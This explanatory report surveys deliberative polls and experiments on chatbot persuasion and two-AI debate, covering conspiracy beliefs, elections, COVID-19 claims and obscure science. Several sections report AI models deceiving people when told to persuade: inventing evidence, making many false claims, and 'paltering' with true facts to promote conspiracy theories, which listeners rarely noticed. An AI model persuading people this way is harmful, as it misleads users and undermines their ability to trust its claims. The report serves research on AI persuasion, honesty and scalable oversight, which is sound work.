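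chance of a lopsided group = 2 × (286 + 78 + 13 + 1) ÷ 2¹³ = 0.09

If the public is evenly split, about four groups at an event with 40 groups of 13 would have at least ten members on the same side by chance. If the public is split 70 to 30, the chance that a group has at least ten members from the majority is 42%. The more one-sided public opinion is, the more the discussion depends on the briefing and the moderator for the other side's arguments.

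The results from Dallas don't look much like group polarization. The midpoint between the two parties' averages is a rough guide to where the participants stood as a whole, though it leaves out independents. On three of the six proposals in the table, this midpoint crossed from one side of the scale to the other. For example, it fell from 5.8 to 4.5 on the $15 minimum wage. On the other three proposals, it moved further in the direction it already leaned.

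A group may also move further in its original direction because it heard good reasons to do so. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, propose a statistical method for measuring persuasion within small groups. The success of deliberative polls doesn't refute Sunstein's argument about ordinary conversation. The organizers accept that it applies to unstructured talk, where people mostly discuss politics with those who share their views.

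### Who attends

A deliberative poll begins with a random sample, but many people in it don't attend. In New Haven, 133 people attended out of 1,032 interviewed. At Europolis, 348 attended out of 600 invited. Sanders points out that people willing to give up a weekend to talk about immigration may be readier to change their minds about it, and that researchers can't check this directly. Weighting the results by age, education or earlier opinions doesn't solve the problem, because two people who match on all three can still differ in how open they are to persuasion.

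This matters most for the claim that a poll shows what the whole public would think. Suppose that 13% of a sample attend, that support for a proposal rises by 20 points among them, and that nobody else would have changed their mind:

change across the whole public = 0.13 × 20 + 0.87 × 0 = 2.6 points

If the people who stayed at home are just as persuadable, the figure is 20 points. The poll can't show where the true value lies between these figures. The comparison inside the New Haven poll avoids part of the problem, because everyone in it attended and only the order of topics differed. It is good evidence that discussion changed the participants' opinions, but it doesn't show that discussion would change everyone else's.

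Paying participants helps attract people who would never spend a weekend on politics unpaid. At Europolis, the organizers covered travel and paid a small daily fee. But people who have enjoyed a free trip may want to please the organizers, and could shift their answers toward what they think the organizers hope to hear.

### A briefing on settled science

A briefing must be both balanced and accurate, and these aims conflict when one side lacks evidence. The briefing book for the climate poll, the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *Climate and Energy* (2021), deals with this by separating the facts from the proposals. Its introduction states that 97% of climate scientists agree that human activity is raising temperatures, and the arguments for and against the policy proposals come later.

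The book gives a weight-of-evidence presentation in a few sentences. It considers whether the mainstream account might be wrong, and reports that some scientists think the models are too crude, the human contribution is small or the harm is exaggerated. It then says that an "overwhelming majority" of other scientists and scientific institutions have the highest confidence in the account, based on data from many independent sources.

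The briefing book has two weaknesses. It tells readers that most scientists reject the dissenters' claims but not what is wrong with those claims, so someone who finds them convincing has no reason to doubt them except the number of scientists who disagree. It also uses "net zero", the point at which people add no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than they remove, as a reference point because most nations and much of business have adopted it. Net zero is a policy goal, and someone who opposes it might feel that the organizers had settled part of the argument in advance. That could account for some of the movement toward climate action, though the poll can't show how much.

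Vetting also depends on who the advisers are. A panel that included someone determined to deny that humans are causing global warming might have insisted on a vaguer sentence than the one about 97%. Organizers therefore have to judge which disagreements are reasonable before they ask the two sides to check the text.

### Copying the method with two AI advocates

An AI debate could begin, as the climate poll did, with a short statement of the facts that both advocates have to accept. Someone who doubts that smoking causes lung cancer would learn at the start that scientists overwhelmingly agree it does, and why, and the advocates would argue about the cigarette tax. For common questions, a developer could ask experts with opposing views to check the statement, though nobody could do this for every question that people ask a chatbot.

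The software that moderated the climate poll could also serve as a template. A third AI system could keep the two advocates civil, make sure each answers the other, and ask the listener whether she has heard enough from both sides. She would have no group to conform to, and she would hear both sides argued even if nearly everyone she knows agrees with her.

Listening to two AI advocates would not let her meet people who disagree with her. A Republican in Dallas might have heard another participant describe an undocumented cousin. An AI can tell a similar story, but the listener knows the AI has no cousin. The large rise in warmth toward the other party probably came from spending a weekend with its members, so a debate between AI systems is unlikely to reproduce it. Having a panel of AI judges deliberate on her behalf would not help either.

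She would also have less reason to think carefully. The organizers draw on the psychologist Ziva Kunda's finding that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgements to others or think them likely to have consequences. Participants in a deliberative poll explain their views to a dozen strangers and know their answers will be part of a public result. Someone alone with a chatbot has no such audience. The system could ask for her reasons before the debate starts, though she may not mind giving a poor answer to a machine.

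The New Haven experiment left open why opinions changed, and how well the method would transfer to AI depends largely on the answer. If opinions changed because people could question experts on both sides, a pair of AIs could offer that at any hour and for as long as the listener liked. If they changed because neighbours talked to each other, better AI advocates would not replace those conversations. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some people the briefing and a question session, others the briefing and a group discussion, and others only the briefing.

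## Arguing with a chatbot: belief change without backlash

Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, who question experts on both sides alongside their neighbours, a person talking with a chatbot is alone with a single well-informed advocate. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested such conversations on people who believed in conspiracy theories, whom many researchers had thought almost immune to evidence. Belief in the theories fell sharply, and the effect was essentially unchanged two months later.

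### What changed people's minds

In the 2024 experiments, people described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why they believed it. A language model condensed this into one statement, and they rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which was given their reasons and instructed to talk them out of the theory, and rated the statement again. The effects were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in the two experiments, whereas ordinary corrections of conspiracy theories tend to have modest effects.

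People may have changed their minds because the evidence was good, but they might also have trusted a machine that seemed neutral, warmed to a partner who took them seriously, or given in to the amount of text. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations on 2,193 Americans by repeating the procedure and changing one feature at a time. The chatbot was GPT-4 in the first experiment and GPT-5.2 in the second.

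| Conversation | Experiment | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | First | 10.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform people, not persuade them | First | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its answers short | First | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | First | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate with the AI | First | 11.9 |
| AI has instructions to avoid evidence and reasoning | First | 3.8 |
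| Standard | Second | 14.6 |
| One tailored message instead of a conversation | Second | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | Second | 1.4 |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The model still responded that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. To someone who thought the American government had staged the 9/11 attacks, for example, it might talk about the victims and the first responders. These conversations averaged 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the others. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it, compared with 16.5% after the standard conversation.

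The ban removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. The other comparisons in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect. Telling people about the AI's aim could therefore have reduced the effect by a few points without being detected.

Two of these results bear on AI debate, where listeners know that each system is trying to win. Neither knowing that the AI was meant to change their minds nor expecting a debate made people reject its arguments. Suspicion of a political motive may be more damaging. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to persuade people of the consensus among academic economists on questions that many people get wrong. ChatGPT was less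 persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased.

### Looking for backlash

As in Guess and Coppock's experiments, the average could hide a minority who moved the other way. Suppose that one person in ten becomes five points surer of the theory, and the other nine become 12.7 points less sure on average:

overall change = 0.9 × (−12.7) + 0.1 × 5 = −10.9 points

This equals the average fall after the standard conversation in the first experiment. One way to look for a backfire effect is therefore to examine the groups where it seems most likely.

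In *Just the Facts*, belief fell at every level of initial conviction, including among the fifth of participants who started out most convinced. It fell by 8.0 points among people who called the theory very or extremely important to how they saw the world. In the second experiment, people who said that most of their friends and family shared the belief ended 7.3 points lower than similar people in the control group. Belief also fell among people with little trust in AI, though by less than among people who trusted it. Average belief did not rise in any of these groups.

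That is good evidence against a general backfire effect, but some individuals may still have become surer of their beliefs. After the first experiment's evidence-based conversations, Costello and colleagues asked people what they thought of the AI's comments. Of the 1,058 who answered, 474 had ended no less sure than they began. That figure combines people whose certainty had not changed with people who had become surer. Even a separate count of those who became surer would need a comparison group, because some people give a slightly higher number the second time they answer the same question.

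Participants started at about 80 on average, so the scale also has the ceiling problem that Velez and Liu met. A rating taken right after the conversation can't show whether people who thought they had beaten the AI would be harder to persuade next time, as the exam experiments suggest they might be.

The people who did not change their minds mostly complained that the AI's answers lacked depth or evidence, or that it was biased. This fits with another finding from the second experiment, that people who thought the counterarguments they had heard before were weak also changed their views less.

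### Elections, policies and expert persuaders

People might hold on more tightly to an attitude, such as a preference for a presidential candidate, than to a claim of fact, such as a conspiracy theory. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, with chatbots that argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the American experiment had more than 2,000 participants, and that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris.

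Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in all three countries, people moved toward the candidate they liked less. One would expect a backfire effect in these people, since they supported the other candidate. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would appear in a real campaign. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots were far less persuasive when they could not use facts.

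In a much larger set of experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Compared with a control group, people moved an average of 9.4 points out of 100 toward the position the model argued for. Those who initially disagreed with it moved 15.2 points. They had more room to move, but if opponents had typically hardened their views, they would have moved away from the model's position.

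Giving people a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinions 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

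A related team, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They paired 6,923 people with either an AI or a human, without telling them which. In three of the four experiments, participants discussed British policy questions. The human persuaders included elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

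| Persuader | Shift in attitude compared with a control group (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Without that limit, it sent 294 words at a time almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when limited. The number of claims statistically accounted for most of the difference between AI and humans. An earlier experiment by Schoenegger and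 colleagues on truthful and deceptive persuasion had linked a model's advantage over paid humans partly to emphatic wording, but such wording did not explain the advantage here.

Again, opponents did not harden their views. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

These effects on attitudes faded more than the effects on conspiracy beliefs had. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the shift remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This may be because someone who learns a fact that undermines a theory can still remember it two months later, while an attitude to a policy depends on many considerations, and the chatbot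 emphasized only some of them for a few minutes. But the studies also differ in their participants and in how long they waited to follow up, so this explanation is tentative.

### More persuasive and less accurate

If chatbots persuade by supplying many claims, it matters whether the claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to check the claims in their 2025 experiments against the web, and compared some of its results with the judgments of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were accurate, but the features that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate too. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to give many facts, compared with 78% under other strategies. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version and 12.5 points less accurate.

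The researchers then estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions. Such a system would shift opinions 15.9 points, about 70% more than average. It would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, whereas the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate:

false claims per conversation, most persuasive system = 22.1 × 0.297 = 6.6

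false claims per conversation, average = 5.6 × 0.160 = 0.9

A listener would hear about seven times as many falsehoods in exchange for that extra 70%.

The falsehoods seem to be a side effect of making more claims, not the reason those claims persuade people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both December 2025 studies, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A plausible explanation for the falsehoods is that a model asked to produce 25 claims runs out of accurate ones.

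Instructing a model to be honest doesn't guarantee even-handedness either. Nature Asia quotes Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai's concern that the models in the election experiments spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". Models arguing for one side would then mislead listeners more than models arguing for the other, although nobody had chosen to deceive them.

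Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. In the contest between AI and human experts, the share of false claims people heard was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### Arguing for the conspiracy

The clearest test of whether truth has an advantage is to have the same model argue both for and against a false theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, did this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. Software with access to the web rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so an AI arguing against a theory was nearly always arguing for the truth. The first three experiments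 used GPT-4o, without its safeguards in one of them. The fourth used newer models that were allowed to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when AI argued for the theory | Change in belief when AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
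| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

GPT-4o was about as persuasive when promoting a theory as when refuting one, with or without its safeguards. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 was more persuasive when promoting a theory, while Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive when refuting one. Gemini also told the largest share of falsehoods and was the least persuasive of the three when it argued for a theory, which supports Rand's point that inventing evidence doesn't help much.

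People did not notice that they were talking to the dishonest side. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for a theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84) and said it had told them more they didn't know. This makes sense because most people have heard the official account, fewer have heard a detailed case against it, and the AI was agreeing with something they half believed.

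Arguing for the truth did produce large shifts more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. A shift that large is therefore a small clue that the AI was honest. If honest and dishonest AIs are equally common, the odds that it was honest are 16 to 7, or about 70%. For someone who moved by less than 40 points, the odds are 84 to 93, so she has learned almost nothing about the AI's honesty.

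People were also more careful in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. The share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard the case against it. When Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for the theory, the share rose by 4 to 9 points, and none of those rises was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care when sharing a dubious claim could hurt their reputation. However, nobody published the posts.

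Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two-thirds and left the effect of refuting one intact. Promotion weakened partly because GPT-4o sometimes found no accurate arguments for the theory. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory under this instruction, it did not do so, and often it argued against the theory, so belief fell. GPT-5.2, without any such instruction, argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it. Belief in those theories fell by 14.0 points on average because the model had argued against them, so the fall only resembles a backfire effect.

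Even with the instruction, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories. It could emphasize suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put two true statements side by side so that they implied a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*. A fact-checker who examines one claim at a time will miss it. The tobacco companies did much the same with genuine studies.

### One persuader and no reply

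All these experiments were a form of consultancy, in which the AI's only opponent was a person who usually knew less. Strong effects from one persuader don't predict how two opposing persuaders would affect the same listener.

Take the people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, whose average belief was 55. If GPT-4o without safeguards argued for the theory and an identical system argued against it, and the two effects simply added up, the result would be:

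55 + 13.6 − 12.1 = 56.5

People would end up almost exactly where they started, unsure about a theory that is almost certainly false, even though each advocate had been highly persuasive. The experiments provide little evidence about people who were already confident the theory was false, since the researchers recruited only people who believed it or were undecided.

The effects might not add up, though, because the advocates would be answering each other. A listener can't check 37 claims in 14 minutes, but an opposing AI can pick out the weakest ones. It could also point out the drug trials that a selective advocate left out. And when both sides can make many claims, neither gains an advantage from volume.

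The closest evidence comes from people who had heard an AI argue for a theory. The researchers told them that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before they heard any arguments. So a good reply can more than undo the damage. But the researchers had told these people which AI had misled them, and that AI had no chance to respond. In a debate, each side can accuse the other of misleading people, and listeners have to work out for themselves whose accusation is right.

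The AI in these conversations also answered the listener's own reasons. Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. In *Just the Facts*, a single message that addressed the person's reasons kept about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. If tailoring matters, a debate should begin by asking the listener what she thinks and why, so that the opposing advocate can respond to her reasons instead of her side's usual arguments.

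The measure of success also differs. A persuasion experiment measures how far people move toward a side that the researchers chose. If the AI argues against a false theory, people who move toward its side also move toward the truth. But in the 2024 method, the model is told to argue against whatever theory a person names, and some conspiracies are real. An equally fluent refutation could talk someone out of a true belief, and that would count as a success in the experiment. With two advocates, one would defend the theory, and a listener who was right to believe it could hear why.

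## Two AI debaters on COVID-19 claims: the 2025 trial

The chatbot experiments gave each listener one advocate. Rahman and colleagues compared hearing one AI with hearing two debate, using disputed claims about COVID-19. People's accuracy in judging the claims rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing a single AI. This is the most direct test of whether paired advocates can correct factual beliefs on a subject where people already have strong opinions. But the single AI argued for the wrong answer half the time, which makes it a much worse adviser than the chatbots most people use.

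### The judges and the claims

The researchers surveyed 650 Americans about the pandemic and chose 68 who gave clear, consistent answers to be judges. Half held mainstream scientific views and half were sceptics, whom the researchers defined as people who believed that COVID-19 was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

The researchers looked for claims where a non-expert who thought carefully would find the false answer as believable as the true one, and where people's existing views were likely to affect their first guess. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, consistently helps patients in hospital with COVID-19. Another was that talking can launch droplets small enough to hang in the air for eight to 14 minutes. True and false claims were equally common.

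Each session went as follows:

1. The judge read a claim, called it true or false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
2. In a debate, one copy of OpenAI's model GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. In a consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer that the researchers had assigned at random.
3. The exchange lasted three rounds, and in each one the judge wrote a question or comment. In a debate, the rounds consisted of opening arguments, rebuttals and closing arguments.
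4. The judge gave a final answer and confidence rating, and explained the decision.

Both sides could cite web pages that the researchers had collected in advance. Pages supporting the truth were easy to find, but for the false side the researchers often had to search unreliable sites or go far down the search results. The advocate for the false answer therefore had better material than a quick search would have found. The judges could not open any of the pages and had to decide which sources to believe from what the two advocates wrote about them.

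### What debate added

In the 448 debates, the number of right answers from judges rose from about 283 beforehand to 314 afterward. In the 448 consultancies, where judges heard from a single AI, it fell from about 275 to 269, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

The judges' final accuracy was 10.1 percentage points higher after a debate than after a consultancy. They were already 1.8 points more accurate before the debates than before the consultancies, so debate's advantage in the change in accuracy was 8.3 points.

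The two groups also differed in a way that could favour debate, because the researchers did not assign people to debate or consultancy at random. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, averaging between six and seven each. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This selection and the earlier practice with an AI that was often wrong could each have made the debate judges better at weighing arguments.

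The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% is more reliable evidence because it compares the same judges' answers before and after each debate. It shows that careful, practised judges learned something from the debates, but not that a typical user would learn as much.

The debaters and the single advisers argued somewhat differently. Two language models classified the tactics in each session, and they agreed that the debaters had presented conflicting evidence on 67% of claims, compared with 43% to 56% for the single advisers. Appeals to emotion and attempts to build rapport were rare. The models agreed that a debater had pointed out an inconsistency or fallacy on only 7% or 8% of claims. The case for debate assumes that an opponent will expose the flaws in a bad argument, but GPT-4o seems to have done this less often than it presented evidence of its own.

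Advocates for false answers appealed to critical thinking more often than advocates for true ones (23% versus 15% among single advisers speaking to mainstream judges). Urging people to question what they have heard is generally good advice, but it also helps an advocate who has little evidence and needs only to raise doubt.

### Sceptics and mainstream judges

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate. Rahman and colleagues say debate helped sceptics who had misjudged a claim move toward the truth, but the difference for sceptics was not statistically significant. With about 220 sessions of each kind, 4.7 points is about one standard error, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. The results are therefore consistent with debate helping sceptics a good deal or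 not at all.

The gain among mainstream judges is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it, though the selection of judges could explain part of it. The trial does not establish that debate helps mainstream judges more than sceptics, because the test of whether the benefit depended on people's prior views was not significant (p = 0.13).

Much of the apparent difference between the groups comes from the consultancies. After hearing a single AI, mainstream judges had 0.70 times the sceptics' odds of being right. Given overall accuracy of 60%, that means roughly 56% for mainstream judges and 64% for sceptics. After debates, the figures were about 71% and 69%, so mainstream judges gained more because they had done worse with a single AI. They may have been readier to believe an AI that sounded authoritative, but the gap after consultancy was not significant either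 (p = 0.11) and may be due to chance.

These figures also suggest that scepticism about vaccines and masks did not make people much worse at judging these claims. Someone can distrust vaccines and have no opinion on how long droplets hang in the air. The trial is therefore a weaker test of entrenched error than the labels "mainstream" and "sceptical" suggest. It also measured only factual beliefs, not whether the sceptics felt better about vaccination afterwards.

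### Confidence and changes of answer

Rahman and colleagues report that the judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after debates than after consultancies. Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, so a well-calibrated group would have reported an average confidence of about 70. This result is harder to interpret than it sounds because the slider allowed ratings below 50, which have no clear meaning on a true-or-false question. Anyone who is only 30% confident that "true" is correct should have answered "false".

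Debate also reduced *harmful switches*, in which a judge changes a right answer to a wrong one. A *beneficial switch* is a change from wrong to right. Counting the two separately shows who gains and who loses, which overall accuracy does not. Among mainstream judges in the debates, about 13% of initially right answers turned wrong, and about 43% of initially wrong answers turned right.

Judges who started with the right answer were therefore much less likely to change it than judges who started with the wrong one, as one would expect if the truth usually looks stronger. This is also good evidence against a general backfire effect on factual claims, since judges who started out wrong often gave up their answer after hearing the case against it.

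### AI judges as stand-ins for people

The researchers repeated the experiment with AI judges. Some were copies of GPT-4o, each told to answer as one of the human participants, with that person's age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3% when they did not. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a profile was right 69.8% of the time.

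An AI judge could in principle hear the debate for a user and report a verdict, but the results don't show that researchers can use AI judges to predict how people will react. After debates, GPT-4o judges given a profile of the human judge's opinions gave the same answer as that person on 66% of claims, compared with 50% expected by chance. AI judges without a profile matched slightly more often, on 68%, so describing a person's opinions to GPT-4o did not make its verdicts more like that person's.

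Debaters may have gained little by tailoring their arguments to the judge, since the gap between 78.5% and 77.3% is small. Human judges might respond differently to tailored arguments, but the human trial couldn't test this because its debaters knew nothing about the judges.

### A single adviser free to choose its side

An AI that argues for a randomly assigned answer is a reasonable model of a dishonest or manipulated adviser. Anyone who always believed it would be right half the time. Comparing debate with such an adviser is useful for studying how to supervise systems that developers can't trust. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to ask one chatbot or watch two debate, because an ordinary chatbot chooses its own answer and usually tries to give the right one.

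In the climate part of the study, Rahman and colleagues let a single AI choose its side. It was right 92.5% of the time, and debate's advantage over consultancy shrank to 3.8 percentage points. At that margin, someone would have to hear about 26 debates to gain one right answer that a consultancy would not have given them, compared with about ten on the COVID-19 claims.

The climate result is harder to apply to ordinary listeners than the COVID-19 one. Of the climate claims described in the paper's appendix, 146 were true and 37 false, so a judge who always answered "true" would have been right about 80% of the time. The appendix also states that only AI judges assessed those claims, but the abstract lists climate among the results for human judges. The 3.8 points may therefore be a poor guide to how much people would gain.

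The advantage is smaller because, when the single adviser is right 92.5% of the time, an opposing advocate can correct it on at most 7.5% of questions. On the rest, the opponent is arguing for something false and can only waste the listener's time or mislead her. The opponent has many more errors to correct if the adviser is wrong half the time.

The right comparison depends on how much the listener can trust the company behind the adviser. If an advertiser or a government has secretly told a chatbot to promote one answer, then whenever that answer is wrong, the user is in much the same position as the judges in the COVID-19 consultancies. Debate would then help by considerably more than 3.8 points, as long as the second AI is independent of the first.

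### When most people already know the answer

The trial's judges started out right 63.2% of the time, because the researchers had chosen hard claims. On many questions that people ask an AI, a much larger share of people already know the right answer, so debate has more chances to mislead people and fewer to correct them.

The switching rates show how much this matters. Rahman and colleagues don't make the following calculation, but it follows from their rates for mainstream judges. If a share *p* of people start out right, 87% of them stay right, and 43% of the others become right:

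share right after the debate = 0.87 × *p* + 0.43 × (1 − *p*) = 0.43 + 0.44 × *p*

Debate leaves average accuracy unchanged when *p*, the share of people who start out right, is 0.43 ÷ 0.56, or about 77%. It raises accuracy when fewer people start out right and lowers it when more do. If 95% started out right, accuracy would fall to about 85%.

Knowledge about smoking is a convenient example because the surveys of smokers in 25 countries found that some harms of smoking are much better known than others.

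| Question | Right before debate | Right after debate, at the trial's rates |
|---|---|---|
| The COVID-19 claims in the trial | 63% | 71% |
| Does smoking cause stroke? | 75% | 76% |
| Does smoking cause heart disease? | 85% | 80% |
| Does smoking cause lung cancer? | 92% | 83% |

Only the first row is close to what happened in the trial. The others are probably too pessimistic, because they assume that people would switch answers about smoking as readily as the judges did about COVID-19. A judge who guesses that men have higher levels of COVID-19 antibodies than women has little reason to stick to that guess, whereas most people who know that smoking causes lung cancer have heard it for years from sources they trust. A listener who is 95% sure of a claim should still be about 90% sure after her side loses one debate of ordinary quality, so she should not switch. Many of the judges who switched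 to a wrong answer had probably been unsure of the right one.

Harmful switches would have to become much rarer before debate stopped doing damage, however. If 95% of people start out right and 43% of the rest still come round, debate breaks even only when about 2% of the right answers turn wrong:

0.05 × 0.43 ÷ 0.95 = 0.023

That is about a sixth of the rate in the trial. People who are wrong about a familiar fact may also be more stubborn than people who are wrong about an obscure one, which would lower the 43%. If both rates halved, the break-even point would still be 77%, because it depends only on their ratio. Accuracy would then fall from 95% to about 90%.

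The switching rates are rough estimates. If mainstream judges started out right about as often as the whole group did, the 13% represents about 19 sessions and the 43% about 37. With numbers that small, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 70% to 85%. Most of the familiar facts that public health campaigns try to protect would still be above or near the top of that range. The break-even point may also be different for sceptics.

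Counting switches also misses some of the harm. The woman who rightly believes that smoking causes lung cancer could go from 95% sure to 60% sure after a debate and still answer "true", so she would not count as a switch. The judges' confidence ratings could reveal such drops if the researchers reported them separately for people who started out right and stayed right, on claims that the evidence settles.

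A company that wanted to offer debates could estimate in advance where they would help. Surveys show how many people already know the answer to common questions, and a small trial on each type of question would show how often people switch from wrong answers to right ones and from right to wrong. Debate increased the number of right answers on the COVID-19 claims, where more than a third of first answers were wrong. On lung cancer, however, even a modest rate of switches from right to wrong would lose more right answers than the debate could add.

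## Two AI debaters on unfamiliar science: the 2026 trial

Carro and colleagues tested AI debate on questions that most people can't answer, where an opposing advocate should have the most errors to correct. The share of people who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards. People who questioned a single AI, which might be arguing for either answer, did not improve. When the researchers used AI judges instead of people, some moved further toward the beliefs the researchers had given them. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

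### Questions that split people in half

The researchers picked ten scientific and technical subjects that they expected few people to know well, such as mirror molecules, exascale computers and images of black holes. For each subject they wrote one true and one false general statement. The false statement about aviation is that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably reach the speed of sound.

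They then wrote ten narrower questions on each subject, 100 in all, each with a true and a false answer. One is about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true answer is that the United States banned them and so held back an existing market. The false answer is that the government funded exploratory research and then decided the idea was not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist should find the false answer easier to believe.

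The researchers had each person begin by choosing between the two general statements, rather than planting false beliefs. The topics were obscure enough that the choices split roughly in half. Where one side was too large, the researchers removed some of its members at random. An even split lets them count both the people debate misleads and the people it corrects.

Each person then answered one narrow question, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate about it and answered again. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds of up to 100 words each. Neither knew the reader's beliefs, and each had to stay consistent with its general statement. In the aviation debate, one copy cited Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. The other had to deny that such aircraft worked, arguing, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

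Each person read at most one debate, because what they learned from it could have affected how they judged another. In the COVID-19 trial, each judge heard roughly nine debates.

The researchers wrote the answers themselves, and no specialists checked them. For example, the researchers counted it as true that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. Scientists have printed tissues such as skin and cartilage, but someone thinking of hearts and kidneys may deny that anyone has printed an organ, and she would be marked wrong.

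### What the debates changed

The five human experiments produced 507 judgments. The 57.6% figure comes from only 92 of them, but people in two other experiments also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| What people did | People | Right before | Right after | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right |
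|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 38 (41%) | 53 (58%) | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 66 (52%) | 80 (63%) | 7 of 66 | 21 of 61 |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 53 (50%) | 57 (54%) | 14 of 53 | 18 of 52 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 157 (48%) | 190 (59%) | 25 of 157 (16%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |
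| Questioned a single AI | 80 | 41 (51%) | 39 (49%) | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

The improvement among the first 92 people is statistically significant even after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran (p = .028). Their final accuracy, 53 right out of 92, is less impressive, because guessing would produce a result at least that good about one time in eleven.

Only four of the 38 people who started out right changed their answer after the debate. If it had merely confused people into guessing, about half would have.

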